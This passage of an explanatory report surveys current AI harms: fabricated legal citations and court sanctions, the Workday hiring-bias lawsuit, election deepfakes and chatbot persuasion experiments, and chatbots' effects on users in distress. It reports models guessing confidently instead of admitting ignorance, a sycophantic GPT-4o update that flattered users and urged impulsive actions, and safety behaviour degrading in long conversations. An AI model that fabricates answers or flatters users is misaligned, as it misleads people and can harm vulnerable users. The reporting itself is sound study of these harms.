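That first case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was an injury claim against the airline. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the legal researcher Charlotin. The lawyers also had to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

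Researchers call a confident false answer of this kind a hallucination. A language model writes by predicting what text is likely to come next, and legal citations all follow the same format, so a model can easily produce a convincing citation to a case that never happened. Developers could train models to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, so the student should always guess. If the exam deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the student's expected score only when the student was more than 50% sure.

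How often a model guesses should therefore depend partly on what its developer rewards, and measurements support this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know, among the questions it failed to answer correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. These are all recent models from leading companies, so capability can't be the main reason the highest rate is about 15 times the lowest. Newer models also don't consistently guess less. OpenAI's rate fell from 86% for the older GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's rose from 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, although Artificial Analysis may have used different settings for the older models.

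A model that rarely guesses may still be less useful than one that guesses often. Suppose one model answers 70% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, so it gives false answers to about 18% of questions. A weaker model that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 4% of the rest gives false answers to about 2%, but it leaves more than half the questions unanswered. Someone looking for ideas might prefer the first model, while a lawyer checking precedents should probably prefer the second. The harm from invented facts can therefore grow or shrink as models improve, depending on which of these customers the developer has in mind.

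Companies that sell research tools to lawyers have also tried having the model look up real documents before it answers, but false answers are still common. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

### Have court filings become cleaner?

Charlotin's database counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, after the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, complained in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November. He attributes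 the decline mostly to better models and tools.

Lawyers are still using AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If use is rising while cases fall, the error rate per filing has probably fallen faster than the number of cases.

The figures for recent quarters will probably grow, because judges often rule months after a filing and Charlotin may find their decisions later still. The errors are also changing. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) describes false quotations and claims that are harder to discover than invented cases. A clerk can expose an invented case with one search, but has to read the opinion to find that a brief has misdescribed a real one. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026)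 summarises an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented real ones and 20% were false quotations. If better tools mainly remove invented cases, the count of court cases with known errors will fall faster than the number of errors.

The typical fine has stayed small. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers by October. Among the 158 with a meaningful dollar figure, the median was $3,000, less than the *Mata* fine, and the largest was about $110,000. Courts are much harsher on lawyers who repeat the offence or lie about it. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months and wrote that an early apology might have earned them a lighter penalty. In November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer who had cited four invented cases and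 neglected other clients. She had paid nothing towards an earlier $7,500 penalty by the time of her disciplinary hearing, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026).

When a lawyer files false citations, the client can lose more than the lawyer does. In a New York trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief didn't exist, and he kept filing false citations after the judge warned him. The judge entered a default judgment against the client, who lost without a trial. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer later had to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. The client can use an ordinary remedy and sue him for malpractice, but that is slow.

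People without lawyers have less protection. They account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries that Vaquill AI counted. New York judges have spared them large fines, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026), but leniency doesn't repair a case they argued badly because a chatbot misled them. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford called it a scandal that free or cheap AI tools had failed so many of them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Courts sanction whoever files the document, not the company that made the chatbot.

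### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says employers using screening tools from Workday, a human resources software company, rejected him for more than 100 jobs. Some rejections came within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

His first problem was that Workday had neither employed him nor refused to hire him. In January 2024 the court dismissed his complaint because he hadn't shown that Workday was an "employment agency" under federal law. That July, Judge Rita Lin accepted another theory, that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under this theory, the law firm Proskauer explains, employers delegated to the software their traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. According to Duane Morris'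 *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, the court reasoned that employers can't escape liability for discrimination by handing hiring to a third party.

Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on "disparate impact". Under that doctrine, a practice can be illegal even if nobody intended to discriminate, provided it disproportionately screens out a protected group and the employer can't justify it as necessary for the job. Software can screen people out in this way without seeing their race or age. If a company's past managers all went to the same few universities, a tool trained on their careers may favour applicants who did too.

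In her latest major ruling, on 22 June 2026, Lin let most of the newer claims proceed. CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools* reports that she applied California's discrimination law even to people outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly took part in the unlawful conduct from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability or illness. Workday denies the allegations and says its tools look only at job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions.

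Researchers can test for such bias more directly than a court can. In a 2024 audit, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington gave three language models more than 500 real résumés and as many job descriptions, covering nine occupations. They changed only the names on the résumés and had the models rank them. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests and women's names in 11%. These percentages count tests across models and occupations, so they don't measure how many applicants would lose an interview. The audit didn't test Workday's products, but it showed that changing only the name on a résumé can change its ranking.

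The evidence in Mobley's case is less clear. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes that could include millions of applicants. According to lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs' analysis puts rejections of Black applicants more than 18 standard deviations from the expected outcome and rejections of women more than 15. Those figures practically rule out chance, but they are a poor measure of the gap's size. With a million applicants split evenly between two groups, rejection rates of 90% and 91% would differ by about 17 standard deviations.

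Workday replied on 10 November that it made none of the decisions and that each customer chooses and configures the features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and that the plaintiffs reported the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday also wants Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined an age discrimination claim. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

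### When every employer makes the same mistake

Traditional discrimination cases usually concern one employer. An applicant rejected by a prejudiced manager can apply to another company, but this offers less protection when companies use the same hiring software, because it may reject the applicant at each of them.

Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same screening tool, which makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 20%. In both cases the applicant gets two wrongful rejections on average, and each employer's own figures look the same. Only someone who could compare results across employers would notice the difference.

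Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, though not all of them for hiring, and that it processed almost a million applications a day in 2024. The main question before Lin is how closely real employers resemble the ten in the example. If they run essentially the same tool, she can examine one design and settle many claims together. If their settings differ enough to matter, errors are less likely to follow an applicant from job to job, but each applicant may have to prove a separate case. Centralisation also helps regulators, because one repair at a vendor can reach thousands of employers, whereas nobody can quickly retrain thousands of prejudiced managers.

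### Are these harms already manageable?

Ordinary institutions can mostly manage invented citations in court filings, because the other side usually has a lawyer who has good reason to check them. Hardly any other AI harm, including harm to a person in distress who confides in a chatbot, involves an opponent who is paid to find the error.

Rejected job applicants are in a much weaker position because they usually don't see the score and often don't know that the employer used AI at all. CNA cites this as one reason there are so few lawsuits, even though surveys find that more than 80% of American employers use AI tools in hiring. Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) point out in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* that an employer can also win a case without the court ever deciding whether it used AI.

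New York City tried to solve the detection problem with Local Law 144, which requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and notify applicants. Violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 each (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). But a rule that depends on inspection won't do much if inspectors miss most of the violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller's auditors reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

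Critics of the focus on catastrophic AI risk argue that it distracts from people in this position. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell responded to an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful models. They wrote that AI's harms were "real and present" and came from the people and corporations deploying the systems, and they wanted rules forcing companies to be transparent and accountable. The usual reply is that existing laws already cover present harms. In April 2023, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), declared that those laws apply to automated systems, and Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said there was no AI exemption.

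Mobley's case partly supports that reply. Lin applied decades-old statutes to a software vendor, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley. But in 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, so the plaintiffs are now pursuing the theory without the agency's help. According to HR Dive, Workday also argues that federal age law gives older job applicants no disparate-impact claim, a position two federal appeals courts have taken. And if Lin breaks up the age group, its 15,000 members would have to sue separately, which the plaintiffs' lawyers say is unrealistic because of the cost and complexity (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

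None of these obstacles comes from a sudden jump in what AI can do. Hiring bias is a gradual harm that existing law covers, but the law works slowly and leaves out people who can't find out what happened to them. To belong to the age-discrimination group in the Workday case, each person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and an applicant can't see that from a rejection email. Telling applicants when software has scored them would help.

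## Election deepfakes and political persuasion

Disclosure is also the main remedy that American states have chosen for AI in election campaigns. Unlike with biased hiring, people predicted harm to elections years before they saw much of it. Since 2019, researchers, journalists and AI companies have repeatedly warned that a new model would flood an election with false stories or with deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made pictures, recordings or videos of things that never happened. They mostly expected a large, sudden increase, so the record since then is a fair test of that forecast.

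### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, but published only its smallest version. VentureBeat reported that the company feared misuse, including the automated production of deepfakes. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019), the company released a model with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The full version, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the gaps gave OpenAI time to analyse risks and benefits before each larger release.

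Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest version 6.91. Each version was roughly twice the size of the one before, but the second increase in size raised the score by less than a third as much as the first. OpenAI gave that small gain as a reason to release the largest version. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism and other causes. Yet after nine months OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse".

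OpenAI admitted it couldn't know of every threat. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought withholding GPT-2 was pointless because others had already replicated it. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once machine-written text was more reliable and coherent. The quiet nine months were therefore good evidence about GPT-2 but weak evidence about its successors.

### The 2024 elections

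The successors were in wide use by 2024, when the World Economic Forum called misinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compared such warnings with that year's elections.

Kapoor and Narayanan took all 78 election deepfakes that WIRED magazine had collected from around the world and sorted them by whether the maker meant to deceive. In 39 cases, the maker did not. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI, using photo editors, video editors or voice actors. The cost was never more than a few hundred dollars, so the marginal risk from AI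 was small.

People who wanted to deceive voters mostly didn't use AI. Someone made the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory just by cutting the word "not" from a video. One American project that tracked false claims about the 2024 election found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-made content. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI didn't drive either of two major false stories from the last weeks of the American campaign, one about people eating pets and one about hurricane relief.

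Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people look for information that fits what they already believe and aren't fussy about its quality, which is why crude fakes work. People with opposing beliefs reject the same material however polished it is. If that is right, a thousand extra fakes would compete for the attention of the same partisans and convert hardly anyone.

The review has two weak points. WIRED could collect only the fakes that somebody noticed, so its database would miss any deepfake good enough to escape detection, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may have gaps. The cost estimate is also for one fake at a time. A $300 video is cheap for any campaign, but making 10,000 versions for 10,000 kinds of voter would cost $3 million without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that AI makes content cheaper to produce but not to distribute.

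### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent at least $187 million in 2026 on ads made or altered with AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising (NHPR, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). The group had found less than $50,000 in such spending for the 2024 campaigns (UA.News, *US campaigns spent over $137 million on AI ads*, 2026). More than 90% of the 2026 money supported Republicans.

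Some of that growth may come from researchers looking harder for AI ads. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) says researchers find these ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for AI visuals. All three methods find more ads when AI is getting more attention. The total also includes the full spending on an ad whose only AI content is a stock shot of a handshake. But no change in counting could explain a 3,700-fold rise, and lower prices explain more of it. One ad maker said a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

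Of the 220 AI ads that the project had found by 11 October, 27% carried a disclaimer, down from 48% of the first 33 ads it reported in May. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers find some of the ads by searching for disclaimers. Some of the ads were plainly absurd, such as one that put Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan, inside a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians. Others were harder to recognise as fake, such as a video that showed James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, delivering a monologue about God and gender that he never gave.

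None of these figures measures votes. NHPR based its headline on thin evidence: interviews with strategists, who did not think the ads had been pivotal, and the losses of many candidates the ads supported. Ken Paxton's side used deepfakes against John Cornyn in the Texas Republican primary, which Paxton won, and against Talarico in the general election, which he lost. Since nearly all the money backed one party, a bad year for that party would make AI ads look ineffective even if every ad worked.

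Measuring the effect of AI ads would require showing them to randomly chosen voters and comparing those voters with others who saw none. A realistic estimate is that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025) in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. If AI ads work about as well as the ads they replace, their effect would be too small to notice in the results of most races, though it could still decide a very close one. They may work less well, as FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that such ads can backfire on the campaigns that use them.

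### Persuasion by conversation

Researchers have much better evidence about chatbots that argue with people. The largest set of experiments is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, with 76,977 participants and more than 91,000 conversations, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by 11.8 points. Conversations moved people 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message from the same model did.

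Opinions of famous candidates are harder to shift. In a separate experiment with about 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Waldron reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) that the larger shift was about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in earlier elections. In the same team's experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

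*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with a campaign video in the same experiment. Its two studies had 19,145 participants in total. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition by 20 percentage points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted a minute at most, while the typical chatbot wrote more than 600 words. A campaign can get a minute of a voter's attention far more easily than a long chat.

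By 2026 models were also more persuasive than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further, mostly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. After the researchers coached the debaters and held a model to roughly human length and speed, the two tied.

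The 2025 experiments tested what makes a model more persuasive. Telling it to argue with facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Extra training also helped, with a second model predicting which of a dozen draft replies would most change the person's mind. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction to use facts did not help every model, since it made Claude and Grok models more persuasive but GPT models less persuasive.

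Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but instructing the March version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. A campaign therefore gains little by telling its chatbot to lie, but it also faces no penalty if the chatbot makes things up.

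Most of the persuasive effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation in the last week of a campaign should therefore matter far more than one in the spring.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions under their own names. The two experiments involved 14,779 people in total, and in the second, talking with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already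 supported the cause. In an election, that would mean getting supporters to turn out, which experiments that measure only opinions would miss.

All these researchers paid their participants. Nobody knows how many voters would argue about policy with a campaign's chatbot for ten minutes for nothing.

### Could persuasion jump?

So far persuasion has grown slowly with capability. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in training computing would make a model 1.6 points more persuasive, so a hundredfold increase would add 3.2 points. In the 20-step task, by contrast, small improvements suddenly start to produce large gains. Persuasion probably differs because an argument can succeed even if parts of it fail. If a chatbot makes 30 claims and ten of them don't convince someone, the other 20 still can.

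Chen and colleagues tested two generations of models a few months apart, so their data allow a rough check. The table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people taking its side on the American minimum wage.

| Company | August 2025 | Effect | November 2025 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1 | Gemini 3 | 13.6 |
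| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 11.7 | GPT-5 | 14.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 12.7 | Grok 4 | 10.7 |

Grok 4 was the same model both times, so its two-point drop reflects chance and changes in the experiment, which in November had chatbots arguing on both sides of the issue. Relative to Grok, the other three companies' models improved by 1.5 to 4.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. That fits their comparison with an older Claude model, which had done no better than campaign ads, but there was no jump between these two generations.

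Training aimed at persuasion could make models more persuasive faster than general progress does. Two versions of GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be the same size, differed in persuasive effect by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing. Selecting the most persuasive draft raised a small open-weight model, which no company can recall, from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 16 points with every technique combined. That is large, but far below the critical level in OpenAI's first framework, which was the ability to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. OpenAI later dropped persuasion from its list of risks.

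A sudden rise in AI's influence on voters is easier to imagine from wider reach than from a more capable model. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot wins over three in every 100 people who have it. A campaign that gets 1% of voters to have that conversation gains 0.03 percentage points of the vote. If a company gave the same slant to a chatbot that a third of voters already use, the gain would be a full point, and the change could happen overnight with no improvement in the model. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a version of this worry, noting that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for. Small shifts can also decide elections, because a candidate who moves from 49.9% to 50.1% of the vote wins the office.

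### Labels, takedowns and libel

By June 2026 more than 30 states had passed laws covering AI-made media in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley. Most require a visible or audible label. A few states also require one in the file's metadata, and some have outright bans. Congress has passed no general rule, and bills against deceptive deepfakes of federal candidates have stalled in committee.

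Even where a label appears, it may not achieve much. One of Paxton's videos of Talarico showed its label for three seconds, according to UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*. Enforcement is also slow. OPB (2026) reported in July that Oregon was investigating Jonathan Lockwood, a congressional candidate, for failing to disclose AI in his videos. His was the test case for a two-year-old law, and he had already lost his primary by the time of the report.

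Labelling a deepfake also doesn't rebut its accusation. An ad that showed El-Sayed with cards reading "Death to America" carried an AI disclaimer, and its sponsor defended it as grounded in his public statements. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, warned that voters may recognise a video as artificial and still believe its false claim. Similarly, in research on written messages, labelling them as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive. Labels therefore help people tell whether an event happened, but do much less for the candidate under attack.

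Provenance labels record inside a file how it was made or edited. They work only if the toolmaker adds the record and every website preserves it, and a screenshot is enough to lose it. Detecting AI content after the fact is an alternative, but it is difficult. In 2019 OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of GPT-2's text, but the company judged it too weak to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one text in 100 came from a machine, people would have written about five out of six of the flagged texts.

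Platforms can act faster than states, but their rules differ. YouTube requires advertisers to disclose synthetic people or events in campaign ads and puts prominent labels on realistic AI content, while X leaves legal compliance to the advertiser. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia demanded the removal of an unlabelled ad that showed a fake version of him in a beauty salon. On television, such demands are less likely to succeed when the sponsor is a rival candidate, because federal law bars broadcasters from censoring candidates' own ads.

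Libel law works better against invented quotations than against unflattering cartoons. An American politician who sues must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, and courts give satire wide protection. A case can easily outlast the campaign, and damages don't change the election result. The threat of a lawsuit may still influence what people make. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants, influencers and other creators often made their use of AI obvious to limit legal and reputational risks. This may partly explain why so many of the 2026 ads looked like cartoons.

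The clearest success against election deepfakes came under existing law. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, voters got calls from a clone of President Biden's voice telling them not to vote. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. Investigators identified him and the consultant who had hired him, and the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million under long-standing robocall rules, although a New Hampshire jury later acquitted the consultant of criminal charges. PolitiFact observed that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

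Most of these tools address fake pictures, video and sound, for which nobody has measured an effect on votes. They do little about chatbots that are openly identified as AI but argue selectively in text, even though experiments have found that these substantially affect opinion. Vargiu and Nai suggest rules closer to that problem, which would require telling people when they are talking to AI, limit political outreach by chatbots, and make developers reveal what they trained a model to do.

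### A false alarm or a slow harm

Kapoor and Narayanan see past warnings about AI disinformation as a series of false alarms. People predicted waves of it after GPT-2 in 2019, after Meta released its LLaMA model in 2023, and when AI image editing reached smartphones in 2024. Worry about manipulated images predates computers, and a 1912 bill in Congress would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent.

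The other reading is that the harm is gradual and people expecting a wave were watching for the wrong thing. Candidates may spend more of each campaign denying things they never said, and voters may stop trusting real footage. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept one danger, the "liar's dividend", in which a politician caught on a genuine recording dismisses it as AI-generated. In a University of California San Diego survey, 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the 2026 election. That concern could make a liar's denial more believable, but it isn't evidence that deepfakes affected the election.

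The evidence so far favors the view that fears about election deepfakes are a false alarm. Use of fake media has risen enormously, but nobody has shown a matching effect on votes. People who suspect slow damage need to say what would prove them wrong. They could show the same mix of real and fake clips to a new sample of voters every year. If belief in the real clips held steady, their case would weaken.

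The effect of chatbots on voters is less settled, because campaigns have only recently begun to use AI for two-way conversations with voters and the experiments cover only people who were paid to talk. Researchers can measure how much one conversation changes a person's views, but they would need records held by AI companies and campaigns to learn how many such conversations voters are having and which way the chatbots lean.

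## Chatbots and users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, 0.15% show explicit signs of planning or intending suicide, and 0.15% seem unusually attached to the chatbot. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental* (2025), so each 0.15% group is 1.2 million people a week.

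### A small share of a very large number

Six months earlier ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The table applies the October shares to both dates.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | April 2025, 500 million users | October 2025, 800 million users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |
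| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million |

If the share of users who talk to ChatGPT about planning or intending suicide stayed the same, user growth alone raised their weekly number by 450,000. This increase didn't require a more capable model.

The counts are rough. OpenAI warns that a system sensitive enough to find rare conversations will also flag some harmless ones. If the system wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would have been counted by mistake. The system will also miss people who hide their intentions. Some users show more than one sign, so the rows overlap.

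None of this shows that ChatGPT made anyone ill. People who are already suicidal look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot is available at any hour. About 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023 (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*). At that rate, more than 2,000 of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users would die by suicide each week even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have used ChatGPT shortly beforehand.

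It is also hard to tell from surveys whether chatbots make users unhappy. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being about a year later. But unhappy people may be more likely to keep a chatbot companion, and only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey.

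To find out whether a chatbot causes harm, researchers need to compare similar groups of people who use different chatbots, preferably assigned at random. They can't ethically give a suicidal person a chatbot built to agree with everything. They also can't recruit enough people to study rare harms. In a trial with 2,000 people in each group, only about three in each would be expected to show suicidal planning in a given week. An AI company has enough users to study these harms. If it released an update to a million randomly chosen users before everyone else, and the update raised the weekly share from 0.15% to 0.18%, it would see about 1,800 cases instead of 1,500, far too large a difference to be chance. It would also need hospital or death records, because an update might change how people talk to the chatbot without changing how they feel.

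In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2026) searched the hospital records of 215,712 mental health patients and found 28 whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. In 18 cases the chatbot seemed to amplify existing symptoms, and in three it seemed to trigger new ones in a previously healthy person. The count is probably too low because clinicians don't always ask about chatbots. All but four cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but many more people were using chatbots by then. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

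### Flattery, long conversations and engagement

The main suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people give better ratings to answers they like hearing. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI later admitted that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025)). The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release and explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025)).

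Milder sycophancy is common. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the user's side in 51% of a set of disputes in which readers of an online forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version were 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to make amends than those who got a comparison version. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the chatbot again, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. However, the researchers had told the comparison chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable, so some of the difference may come from its criticism rather than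 the sycophantic version's flattery.

A chatbot can mislead people by agreeing with them even if everything it tells them is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that they have made a great discovery in physics. In each exchange, the chatbot mentions one true fact that would be twice as likely if the discovery were real, and leaves out the facts against it. If the person takes these facts as a fair sample, their confidence rises to 78% after five exchanges and 99% after ten. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) develops a formal model of this process, in which the user reasons exactly as probability theory prescribes. It cites almost 300 cases of such spirals documented by the Human Line Project.

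Real delusional spirals can be very long. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of 19 affected users, which contain about 391,000 messages in 4,761 conversations. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average had 82, so a few very long conversations account for much of the total. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety training may degrade in long conversations. In a post quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the company wrote that ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline at first but eventually give an answer that breaks its own rules.

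Longer conversations would carry more risk even without that weakness. A single bad reply to a suicidal person may be enough to do harm, whereas the dangerous project in the 20-step task fails if any step fails. If a chatbot replies safely 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 1,000 messages is 63%. In practice the errors probably cluster in conversations that have already gone wrong, so fewer people get unsafe replies, but those people get many of them.

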